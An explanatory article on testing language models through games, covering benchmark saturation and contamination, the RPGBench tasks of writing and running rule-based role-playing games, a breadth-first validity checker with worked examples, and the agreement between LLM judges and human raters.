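# Testing Language Models with Games: Role-Playing Game Engines, Adversarial Game Suites and Hidden-Role Deception Tests

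## What is a game-based test of a language model?

A game-based test measures a language model by what it does in a game rather than by its answers to a list of questions. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because the model works in text, it can play any game that can be described in text. Software sends the model the position, the model replies with a move, and the software works out what happens next. Researchers call this software, together with its prompts, the harness. The game state is the recorded facts of the game at one moment, such as the score, whose turn it is and who is still alive.

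Researchers usually test language models with benchmarks rather than games. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, define a static benchmark as a set of prompts, the expected outputs, and a function that scores the model's outputs against the expected ones. Every model gets the same questions, so the results are easy to compare, but a fixed set of questions becomes less useful over time through saturation and contamination.

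### Why fixed questions wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level any model reaches, that the scores no longer show which is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The result, $R$, gives a saturation score of $S = e^{-R^2}$, which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. On a test of 500 questions, with the paper's default settings, $S$ is about 0.97 if the leader scores 81% and the fifth model 79%, but about 0.16 if they score 90% and 75%.

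Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, their threshold for high saturation. That count depends on a setting in the uncertainty formula that controls how much the size of a test matters. Changing the setting moved roughly four in five benchmarks into a different band, mostly a neighbouring one. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less.

New tests also saturate quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers had designed to be hard for AI. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a composite index of model ability, replaced that exam with a refined 1,000-question version and removed saturated questions from another of its tests. It also moved 60% of the index to private test sets or held-out answers. Keeping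 tests private may not delay saturation much, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. However, only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak.

Keeping a test private partly guards against contamination, which is the presence of test material, or of the method for solving it, in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which student had reasoned.

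OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example involving SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI tested three models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its audit also found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks that one model had not solved consistently, so some of the models' apparent limits were due to flaws in the benchmark.

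Keeping a test secret prevents only the most direct form of contamination. Angulo and colleagues point out that the training data may still contain the documents the questions were based on, news of how a predicted event turned out, or so many problems of the same pattern that a new one requires little reasoning. They call this last case distributional contamination, and cite models that did well on newly written word problems but often failed once researchers renamed the people or changed the numbers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a related effect, in which training on reworded copies of some benchmark questions raised scores on the other questions in that benchmark, but not on related benchmarks.

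One response is to keep changing the questions. Chen and colleagues define a dynamic benchmark as a dataset plus a transformation that alters it between tests. The transformation can add questions newer than the model's training data, fill templates with new numbers, or have a second model write new items. The last method introduces errors. When people checked one benchmark made this way, they found that about 10% of the items were unanswerable or unfaithful to their source.

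A competitive game goes further by serving as a dynamic adversarial benchmark, in which play produces the content and the difficulty depends on opponents who are trying to win. There is no answer key to leak before a match is played. Distributional contamination remains a concern, however, because models may have trained on the many online guides to games such as chess and Connect Four. A tester could check for it by renaming the pieces or altering the board and comparing scores, the kind of control Angulo and colleagues recommend. Games can also saturate. In tic-tac-toe, for example, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so the results cannot distinguish between two perfect players.

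### Three positions for the model

A model can act as the game engine, creating and narrating the game world, applying the rules and keeping track of the game state, without playing to win. In an example from *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the player is Ann, a detective in Gotham City, and the model runs the world around her, including Batman. Each round, the model decides which events occur, narrates them, offers Ann three possible actions and updates the numbers that track the game state.

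A model can also compete openly, with its aim known to every player. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024) had models play Connect Four. The harness sent one model the current board, received its move, and then sent the updated board to its rival. This continued until a model won, the game was drawn or a player was disqualified. The Squid Game benchmark also has models compete openly, but under heavier pressure.

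In a hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, the model can hold a secret role. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report of a competition for language-model players, includes Secret Mafia, in which a model may be secretly assigned to the mafia at the start and help choose a victim each night. By day it joins the villagers' discussion of who the killers are and tries to get somebody else voted out. The Among Us sandbox, a text version of the video game, also gives models secret roles.

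Whether a behaviour counts as a failure depends on which of these positions the model holds. A model acting as the game engine fails if it misreports the score, but the game rewards a model playing a mafia member for misleading the villagers.

### Who knows what

Games also differ in how much of the state players can see. Players see all of it in games of perfect information, such as Connect Four, but only part of it in games of imperfect information. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck, is about the smallest interesting example of imperfect information. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) includes a Kuhn poker prompt in which the model holds a jack, the betting so far is one check, and the pot is two chips. The model must check or bet without knowing its opponent's card. The jack is the lowest card in the deck, so a bet can only be a bluff.

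Information is asymmetric when some players know more than others. In Secret Mafia, the mafia are an informed minority, while a villager knows only their own role and what has happened in public. Poker, by contrast, hides one card from each side, so the two players are about equally ignorant. Teammates can also have asymmetric information. In the word game Codenames, a spymaster knows which words on the board belong to the team and must use a single-word clue and a number to guide a partner who doesn't.

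*MINDGAMES* sorts its games by incentives as well as information, since players may cooperate, compete, or do some of each. Deception requires both a hidden fact and a reason to exploit it. In Connect Four, both players can see the board, so lying about a piece's position would not work. A spymaster has hidden information but would only hurt the team by misleading a partner.

### Turning play into a score

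A program can check whether a model follows a game's rules if those rules are explicit. In RPGBench, every event has conditions for when it may occur and fixed effects on the game's numbers. The checker looks for events that should not have happened and numbers that the model updated wrongly, and the main mechanics score is the share of rounds without an error. This scoring is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it covers only the written rules, so a game with no errors can still be tedious.

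When a model plays as a competitor, the obvious measure is the result of the game. This measure is objective, but winning depends on more than strategy. In the matches that Topsakal and colleagues ran, the harness warned a model after an invalid move and disqualified it after too many, so a model could win because its opponent could not follow instructions. *MINDGAMES* reports the same problem on a larger scale in a 2025 competition with 944 agents from 76 teams. A small group of error-prone agents skewed the Secret Mafia results, so those rankings may reflect survival of other players' mistakes as much as skill at deceiving or detecting deception.

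Testers rely on a judge to assess qualities with no right answer, such as whether a story is interesting or a character convincing. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output. LLM judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of rounds, but they may not agree with people. *CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) compared its GPT-4 judge's scores with the ratings of three human experts and found a correlation of 0.688, which it calls strong. However, a correlation of that size means the judge's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the experts' ratings, which is a reason to distrust small differences between models' scores.

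### Persona tests and the first game suites

Two lines of work came before current game tests. One grew out of chatbots that play characters, and it tests whether a model stays in character. CharacterEval (2024) uses dialogues of 77 characters from Chinese scripts, and a model trained for the purpose scores the responses. *CPO* (2025), which uses CharacterEval, lists the benchmark's three categories as conversational ability, consistency with the character and attractiveness of the role-play.

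*SocialBench* (Hongzhan Chen, Hehong Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 6,000 questions about 500 characters and uses multiple choice and keywords, rather than a judge, to score the replies. Models that did well as individuals did not necessarily do well in group conversations, where the other characters could cause a character's behaviour to drift.

*PersonaGym* (Samuel and colleagues, 2024) again used an LLM judge. The published version of 2025 covers ten models, 200 personas and 10,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 got the same score as the far less capable LLaMA-3-8b. Samuel and colleagues conclude that greater size and complexity do not necessarily make a model better at personas. Another possible explanation is that the test cannot detect the difference. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives the top PersonaGym score as 4.51 out of 5, which leaves little room for better models to score higher.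 Its stronger criticism is that a model can keep up a persona's voice without predicting what that person would decide.

Of the persona tests, CharacterBox came closest to a game. Wang and colleagues placed two to four characters in a scene and had a narrator model track the consequences of their actions, reasoning that people reveal character more through what they do than what they say. *PersonaArena* (2026) still takes this approach. The tested model plays the protagonist, one fixed model controls everyone else, and three LLM judges score the performance, with a fourth model to settle large disagreements. Persona tests can measure whether a model stays in character, but they aren't games, because they have no rules for a program to check and nothing to win.

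The second line of work tested models as players. AgentBench, in 2023, included a digital card game alongside practical tasks such as querying databases and shopping online, and SmartPlay tested models as agents across a varied set of games. Topsakal and colleagues summarise two more suites from 2024, GTBench and GameBench. In GTBench, which used ten tasks from game theory, models struggled in games with complete information and no chance but did better where chance played a part. In GameBench, GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random moves across nine games chosen to avoid overlap with the models' training data. Topsakal and colleagues instead assumed that nobody had trained the models they tested specifically on tic-tac-toe or Connect Four. The models in all of these suites are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the designs are still used.

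*MINDGAMES* criticizes earlier multi-game suites for measuring social reasoning only indirectly, through win rates or task completion. A win in a bluffing game does not show whether the model read its opponent or got lucky. Most of the suites were also one-off evaluations that could not track progress over time. Win rates also could not show whether a model can keep the game state and enforce the rules, because the harness does both and the player model only chooses moves. Yu and colleagues describe RPGBench as the first benchmark to give those tasks to a model.

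## Can a language model write a role-playing game that works?

RPGBench tests a model on two tasks. In Game Creation, the model writes a game, and in Game Simulation, it runs one for a player. For Game Simulation, Yu and colleagues use only games from the creation task that pass an automatic check.

For Game Creation, Yu and colleagues chose 100 fictional characters who have Wikipedia pages. For each character, they gave the model the text of the page and asked it to write one game with that character as the main non-player character (NPC), meaning a character the engine controls. The model had to write the game in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and follow a fixed schema.

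The request included general advice, such as keeping numbers in a consistent range like 0 to 100 and including ways to fail. Five example games came before the request, formatted as answers to earlier requests. GPT-4o had generated these examples from a game the researchers made by hand. Since GPT-4o was also one of the five models tested, the examples may have been easier for it to imitate than for the other four.

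### Variables, events and endings

Much of the file describes the game world, the player's character, the NPC's personality, the objective and the scenes where events take place. The rules have three parts.

- State variables are numbers that track the game, such as how much the NPC trusts the player. Each has a starting value, a minimum and a maximum.
- Events change the variables. An event's entering condition determines whether it can occur, and its success condition determines whether it succeeds. It has one set of effects for success and can have another for failure.
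- Termination conditions end the game in a win or a loss when the variables meet them.

For example, a small game about getting into a guarded house might have two variables, trust and alarm, which both start at 0, and two events. The player loses when alarm reaches 2.

| Event | Can occur when | Succeeds when | Effect of success | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | trust is below 2 | alarm is 0 | trust rises by 1 | alarm rises by 1 |
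| Break in | always | trust is at least 2 | the player wins | alarm rises by 1 |

Under these rules, the same event in the same state always has the same result, so a program can work out everything that could happen in the game.

### How the checker works

The validity checker does this with a breadth-first search, which examines every state one event away from the start, then every state two events away, and so on. It works as follows:

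1. Put the starting state in a queue and on a list of visited states.
2. Take the next state from the queue and find the events that can occur in it.
3. For each of these events, record that it has occurred, test its success condition and apply the matching effects to get a new state.
4. Note whether the new state is a win or a loss.
5. If the new state is not on the visited list, add it to the list and to the queue.
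6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty or the list exceeds 10 million states.

A game is valid if every event has occurred at least once and the search has found at least one win and one loss. A separate check makes sure that every scene has at least one event.

Each state in the small game is written as (trust, alarm). From (0, 0), Talk leads to (1, 0), while Break in fails and leads to (0, 1). From (1, 0), Talk leads to (2, 0) and Break in leads to (1, 1). At (0, 1), the alarm has already gone up, so both events fail and lead to (0, 2), which is a loss. At (2, 0), Talk is no longer available, but Break in succeeds and the player wins. From (1, 1), either event leads to a loss at (1, 2). Both events have occurred and the search has found both endings, so the game is valid.

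Now suppose Break in requires a trust of 3. Talk is still unavailable once trust reaches 2, so trust never gets to 3. At (2, 0), Break in fails and leads to (2, 1), and another attempt leads to a loss at (2, 2). The search reaches all nine combinations of trust and alarm from 0 to 2 without finding a win, so the game is invalid. Each rule still looks sensible on its own, so a human or model writer can easily miss that the two together make the game unwinnable.

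The pseudocode in Yu and colleagues' paper doesn't match the text. The text requires a game to meet all three conditions, but the last line of the pseudocode joins them with "or", so a game would pass by meeting any one. With "or", the broken version of the small game would pass, since both events occur and the player can lose. Only the requirement to meet all three conditions fits the results. Of the 85 correctly formatted games by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 61%, or about 52, had no unreachable events. All of these would be valid under "or", but the paper reports four valid games.

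The pseudocode also keeps exploring after a win or a loss. If the small game had a third event, Bribe, that opened only when alarm reached 2, the pseudocode would count it as reachable even though the game would already be over. The published results don't show whether the program Yu and colleagues ran had this fault.

The limit of 10 million states could produce the opposite error, rejecting a sound game. A search that hits the limit will miss the states that take the most events to reach, and in many games those include the win. Four variables that each take whole values from 0 to 100 have about 104 million combinations. If events change the values only in steps of 10, the same variables have fewer than 15,000, so the limit would affect only games with many variables or very small changes.

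### What the models produced

Yu and colleagues published these results in February 2025, and all five models date from 2024, so the results are now useful mainly as a record of where models went wrong. In the table, the format and validity rates are shares of all 100 requests. The other three columns show shares of the games that passed the format check.

| Model | Correct format | Valid game | Player can win | Player can lose | All events reachable |
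|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.656 | 0.771 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.828 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.420 | 0.680 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.610 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.01 | – | – | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly refused to write the game because the output would be too long, so its score is almost no evidence of how well it can design one. The other four models usually got the format right, but even GPT-4o wrote a valid game only about half the time. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed by five games in 100, which could easily be chance.

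For all four models, being winnable was the least common of the three conditions, or tied for least common. Most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's games stalled before reaching either ending. DeepSeek V3 usually connected its events properly, but the player could win fewer than half of its games. *SENSE* (2026), which describes a storytelling system, reports related faults in branching stories written by language models, including missing links, lost branches and invented connections.

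Yu and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models cost too much to run. They acknowledged that such models could do better. The omission matters because a model has to trace the consequences of its own rules to know whether a player can win.

### Measuring difficulty

For valid games, Yu and colleagues also estimate difficulty with two ratios. CountRatio is the number of winning endings divided by the number of losing endings. The formula for LengthRatio simplifies to the average number of events on the way to a loss, divided by the average number on the way to a win:

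$$\text{CountRatio}=\frac{\text{winning endings}}{\text{losing endings}},\qquad \text{LengthRatio}=\frac{\text{mean events to lose}}{\text{mean events to win}}$$

A higher value of either ratio is meant to indicate an easier game. If each distinct final state counts as one ending, the small game has one win, after three events, and two losses, one after two events and the other after three. Its CountRatio is therefore 0.5, and its LengthRatio is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

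Wins and losses were roughly equally common in the games written by the three models that Yu and colleagues compared. The average LengthRatio was below 1 for each model, so winning generally took more events than losing. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to write games in which losing took longer.

These ratios describe the layout of a game, and a player's chances of winning can be quite different. The small game has a CountRatio of 0.5, but a player who picks at random between the open events will win one time in four, by choosing Talk twice and then breaking in, and a player who knows the rules will win every time.

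### What the checker misses

A game can be valid without being worth playing. A game with just two events, both always open, one that wins and one that loses, would satisfy all three conditions. A more ambitious game counts no more toward the validity rate than a simple one, and a larger game has more parts that can break. A valid game can also contain dead ends, where no event is open and the player has neither won nor lost, as long as other routes lead to both endings.

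The checker also skips the schema fields that explain each event in words. An explanation could describe an event as calming a guard while its effects raise the alarm. The model that later runs the game receives both, so it would have to deal with the contradiction.

In *STORY2GAME*, Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write stories, list the preconditions and effects of each action, and turn these into code for simple text games. In 24 of 32 stories, every action compiled, meaning the game engine could build it. The most common problem was inconsistent naming, for instance when the model referred to a "key" in one place and a "metallic key" in another.

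They then tested 90 actions that were not in the stories but that a player might try, such as folding a map. About 80% compiled, but only about 60% did what a person would expect. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "drop the bag" action that labels the bag as dropped but leaves it in the player's inventory, so it follows the player from room to room. A search for reachable endings would not detect this error. The 60% figure is rough because the researchers judged the actions by reading the code themselves.

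The closest parallel to RPGBench's checker is in *ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025). *ScriptDoctor* had models write games in PuzzleScript, a small programming language for grid puzzles, and ran a breadth-first search of up to 1 million states on each level. Unlike the models in RPGBench, these models saw the errors and the search results and had up to ten attempts. Giving GPT-4o human-made games as examples raised the share of its games that compiled from 30% to 70%, and the share with at least one solvable level from 0% to 40%. The choice of examples in RPGBench probably affected its results too.

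Earle and colleagues also tested reasoning models. At least one level was solvable in 67% of o1's games, 47% of o3-mini's and 40% of GPT-4o's. Every level had a solution of more than ten moves in only 20% of o3-mini's games and 7% of those by each of the other two models. The samples were tiny, with ten games per model according to the paper, though the percentages are consistent with fifteen.

More usefully, Earle and colleagues found that the most complex games were often solvable despite their broken rules, or even because of them. In one game by GPT-4o, the player moves a wizard and a rogue at the same time. The wizard can teleport through some walls but destroys others without moving, and the search used this quirk to get both characters to their targets. The researchers conclude that information about solvability may not be enough for a model to check whether its rules work as intended.

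### Later tests of models as game writers

Newer models can write small text games that work, at least when they can correct their mistakes. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models write 90 interactive text environments, each a short program with hidden state and a limit of 24 actions. A program first ran each environment to catch errors. The model that wrote the environment then reviewed it in a fresh session, checking among other things that a player could succeed within the limit. The model could make two repairs before it had to start again with a new design, and it rarely used them up.

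The models then played all the environments and solved them in 78.5% of attempts without a hint, even after the environments had been revised to be harder. Each success proves that the instance can be won, and unwinnable games were the most common fault in RPGBench. Where no model succeeded, a language model and a person each inspected the environment for faults. The comparison with RPGBench is loose because the 2024 models had neither a review nor a repair stage. It also does not show how well a model plays, because the models that were best at writing environments were not the best at playing them.

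*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the later work closest in genre to RPGBench. It uses a language model to generate text role-playing games with locations, objects, characters and quests, then automatically checks the games and repairs any problems it detects. The main quests in the six games it used averaged about 20 stages. *AgentOdyssey* needs working games because it uses them to test players, but it does not score the model that wrote them on whether they work.

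Their games also have features that RPGBench's format lacks. Some rules take effect without any action by the player, such as a day-night cycle that makes enemies stronger at midnight. Some actions, such as picking a lock, succeed only with a certain probability. A breadth-first search would have to follow every possible outcome of such an action, so exhaustive checking quickly becomes harder as the rules get more complex.

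Other tests in 2026 asked for complete graphical games, where models are much less reliable. *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models detailed written rules for games such as Snake and Tetris, altered to discourage copying of standard versions. The models could not run their programs before submitting them. They averaged 81 out of 100 for including the right game elements, but 46 for rules and mechanics and 44 for goals and endings. An LLM judge gave these scores, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is large. Because people had designed the rules, the low scores reflect failures to implement a design, not to invent a sound one.

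Some faults appear only when someone plays the game. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives unresponsive controls and unreachable objectives as examples. It tested coding agents, which are models that write, run and revise programs, on 140 games, and the best scored 41.46%. Its verifier replays mouse and keyboard input that the agent submits with its game, so it covers only what the agent chose to demonstrate.

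Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *From Code to Playable Systems* with an evaluator that plays the whole game. They gave agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, design documents for 50 games on five game engines. Each game had to expose its state to the evaluator, much as RPGBench requires explicit variables. The agents earned around nine of the ten points for compiling and loading on every engine, but the evaluator reached the ending in only 16% of runs. The tasks were feasible, since engineers working with coding agents built versions of all 50 games that the evaluator could complete.

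Part of the problem was that agents rarely tested their games. No combination of model and software that Dong and colleagues tried spent more than 13.3% of its steps playing or viewing the game. When they gave three weaker models instructions for testing and repairing their work, the models' scores on 15 of the harder games rose by 14 to 24 points out of 90. RPGBench's models might also have done better if they could have seen the checker's results and tried again.

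However, revising a game using a checker's reports does not necessarily make it better to play. In *AAAWorld* (2026), 63 people played 979 versions of games that models had built to imitate commercial ones, and rated each version as a percentage of the original's quality. Every model's first attempts averaged below 50%. The human ratings correlated only weakly (0.174) with scores from a 41-item automatic checklist of the games' functions.

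*AAAWorld* also compared kinds of feedback over three rounds of revision by GPT-6 Astra. When the model worked from the checklist's reports, its checklist score rose by about 4 points, but the human rating fell by about 3. When it worked from players' comments and scores, the human rating rose by about 5. The players' judgments are also limited, because half of the sessions involved no more than 73 seconds of play, which is long enough to notice poor controls or dull visuals but usually too short to discover that a game has no reachable ending.

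## Can a language model run a role-playing game by its rules?

Yu and colleagues pooled the 125 valid games from the creation task for Game Simulation, the second task in RPGBench. Eight models ran them: the five that had written games, plus GPT-4o mini and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama.

Before play starts, the model gets the whole game file, with every rule and starting value. In each round it then writes, in this order:

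1. an event plan, which lists the events that start or end in the round and gives each ending event's outcome as success or failure
2. the narration, which finishes with three actions the player could take next
3. the new value of every state variable, after the effects of the events that ended.

A simulated player picks one of the three actions at random, and the next round begins. Play stops after ten rounds, before most games are over.

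In the guarded-house game from the last section, trust and alarm both start at 0. If the player chooses to chat with the guard, the model should list Talk as a success, describe the chat, and report trust as 1 and alarm as 0. If it reports trust as 2, it has made a variable update error. If it lists Break in as a success while trust is still 0, it has made an event condition error, because that event needs a trust of 2 to succeed. Starting an event whose entering condition is false is also an event condition error.

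### Counting the mistakes

The mechanics score is the share of rounds with no error of either kind. Two further measures show where the errors lie:

$$\text{event condition error}=\frac{\text{event condition errors}}{\text{events in the round}},\qquad \text{variable update error}=\frac{\text{variables updated wrongly}}{\text{variables in the game}}$$

Yu and colleagues average both over all rounds of all games.

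The mechanics score can be low even when most of the numbers are right. Over ten rounds of a game with eight variables, a model reports 80 values. If it gets one variable wrong in each of four rounds, its update error is 4/80, or 5%, but its mechanics score is 0.6. If all four mistakes were in one round, the update error would still be 5%, but the mechanics score would be 0.9. Games with many variables also give a model more chances to get something wrong in a round.

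The definitions don't specify whether to check each round's values against the true history of the game or against the model's own last report. If a model wrongly raises trust to 2 and then leaves it alone, a checker that follows the true history would count the mistake again in every later round, so a single early mistake could ruin the whole game's score. A checker that starts from the model's last report would count it only once.

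### Story scores and rule scores

These results, like the creation results, cover models from 2024. GPT-4o scored interest by rating each round's narration from 1 to 5, and the paper rescales those ratings to a scale of 0 to 1.

| Model | Interest | Mechanics score | Event condition error | Variable update error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.722 | 0.113 | 0.062 | 0.308 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.602 | 0.554 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
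| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.538 | 0.765 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.693 | 0.088 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.502 | 0.277 | 0.165 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.496 | 0.147 | 0.126 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.466 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.302 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.420 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.284 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest interest score but the lowest mechanics score, and ran about one round in nine without an error. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the rules best but still made an error in nearly a quarter of its rounds.

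Claude's failure was in keeping track of variables, a narrower problem than its mechanics score suggests. It reported about 31% of them wrongly, though that figure may be inflated if the checker carried old mistakes forward. It had the lowest event condition error of the eight models, so it was the best at working out which events the rules allowed and how they should turn out.

Across all eight models in the table, the correlation between interest and mechanics is almost zero (0.01). Without Claude it is 0.63, meaning that the models with more interesting stories tended to follow the rules better, rather than trading discipline for imagination. Eight models are too few to establish either pattern.

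The remaining scores, also from GPT-4o, differ little between models. The quality of the three offered actions ranged from 0.865 to 0.936, and consistency with the main character's personality from 0.583 to 0.598. Consistency with the facts about that character ranged from 0.885 to 0.991, with Gemini 2.0 Flash lowest. This last score is the number of facts the narration supports divided by the number it either supports or contradicts, so leaving a fact out doesn't lower it.

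### Temperature and longer games

Yu and colleagues reran GPT-4o at different settings of temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 lifted the interest score from 0.502 to 0.538 and factual consistency from 0.920 to 0.952. The rise in factual consistency may not mean much, because the main results give GPT-4o 0.902 on what should be the same test as the 0.920. The model followed rules best at the lowest temperature, with a mechanics score of 0.693 at 0.2, compared with 0.629 at 0.5 and 0.643 at 0.8.

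They also let games run for up to 25 rounds. The mechanics score fell from 0.693 to 0.668 and the interest score from 0.502 to 0.440. They concluded that ten rounds are adequate for most measures.

These figures are averages over the whole game, so they don't show how the later rounds went. If nearly all the games ran to full length, the mechanics score for rounds 11 to 25 works out at about 0.65 and hardly changes over those rounds. The interest score keeps falling, to about 0.37 in the last five rounds. That drop is about three-quarters of the gap between the best and worst models other than Claude. Ten rounds therefore look sufficient for comparing how well models keep the rules, but they are a poor test of whether a model can hold a player's interest for a whole game. Yu and colleagues suggest that repetition explains the decline.

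GPT-4o's fairly stable accuracy is a little surprising, since tracking got harder with length in other tests from 2025. In *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o's reconstructions of chess positions got worse as the list of moves grew. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates one cause by editing the chat history to include more or fewer of the model's past mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less prone to this. A model running an RPGBench game also takes its own earlier numbers as input.

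*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) used simpler tasks, in which a model reads a starting state and some updates and then answers a question. Older and smaller models did much worse once there were two updates. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B continued to do well, especially when they reasoned step by step. Yet two models closely related to Llama 3 70B scored only 0.162 and 0.204 on mechanics in RPGBench. Following a few updates is evidently much easier than choosing events, testing their conditions, writing a scene and then reporting every number. RPGBench's output format also puts the story between the event plan and the numbers, with no separate step for calculating them.

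### What human readers thought

Yu and colleagues recruited 15 people to rate 20 simulated games as a check on the LLM judge. Raters read each game round by round, and every game got four sets of ratings for interest, facts and actions.

The comparison uses each model's average score. On interest, the human and GPT-4o averages differed by 0.317 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their correlation was 0.14. People gave all eight models higher scores than GPT-4o did. On the original five-point scale, the human averages ranged from 4.2 to 4.4 and GPT-4o's from 2.6 to 3.9.

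People also saw much less difference between the models. They rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as equally interesting, at 0.856, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 just behind at 0.850. Claude's clear lead in the main results comes from GPT-4o's ratings alone.

The study is too small to show that GPT-4o's ratings are unrelated to people's. With eight averages, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8. If the 20 games are the total for all eight models, each average rests on only two or three games. When the researchers split the human ratings into two groups, the correlation between the groups on interest was only 0.51. Part of the disagreement came from differences in taste. A rater who disliked combat, for example, gave low scores to any game with a lot of fighting.

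People and GPT-4o also answered different questions. People gave one overall rating for consistency with the facts, whereas GPT-4o checked each fact separately. For the offered actions, people answered two yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o applied three five-point scales. Interest was the fairest comparison, because both rated it from 1 to 5.

The results for personality were the strangest. The raters filled in a ten-item questionnaire about the main character, with statements such as "Reserved, quiet", and a formula turned their answers into the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The score measures how close these traits are to those in the game file. The two groups of human ratings correlated at -0.31 with each other, and GPT-4o's scores correlated at -0.69 with people's. People's average scores for the eight models all lay between 0.627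 and 0.667, so these correlations may be mostly noise.

The formula itself appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it calculates neuroticism by adding the rating for "calm, emotionally stable" to eight minus the rating for "anxious, easily upset". A high total describes a calm character, which is the opposite of neuroticism. Suppose a game gives its main character the lowest neuroticism, 1 out of 5, and the model portrays all five traits perfectly. The formula would put the character's neuroticism at 5, and the personality score would be

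$$1-\frac{\sqrt{4^2}}{4\sqrt{5}}\approx 0.55$$

instead of 1. All eight models scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on the full set of games. If the researchers' program followed the printed formula, those low scores say as much about the formula as about the models.

They also asked people and GPT-4o directly how well the story matched each trait. People agreed with each other more on this question (0.65), but GPT-4o's scores still correlated negatively with theirs (-0.30). GPT-4o's scores from the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so it is unclear what either method measures.

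### When an LLM judge can grade a story

Later studies of LLM judges reach very different conclusions, largely because the judges answer different kinds of questions. On narrow questions, the judges do almost as well as people. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had people label 100 stories for features such as genre, tone and completeness. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports similar results for the more recent GPT-5.1 as a judge of role-play. Its scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

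LLM judges do much worse at rating how creative or surprising a story is. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings from 115 people on 200 short stories, half written by people and half by recent models. People rated the two halves about equally for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave all 100 AI-written stories a 5. Its surprise scores for the human-written stories had almost no correlation with people's (a rank correlation of 0.01). Each story had only about two human ratings, which would weaken any correlation but can't explain the judge's perfect scores for the AI-written stories.

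*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a similarly weak correlation (0.159) between human and LLM scores, but its LLM judges had the opposite bias, tending to rate plots as unoriginal. Average creativity scores may therefore depend more on the judge and prompt than on the stories.

RPGBench's question about interest is similarly broad. GPT-4o gives a rating from 1 (least interesting) to 5 (most interesting), but the prompt does not define the scores in between. The prompts for scoring the three offered actions describe what each score means.

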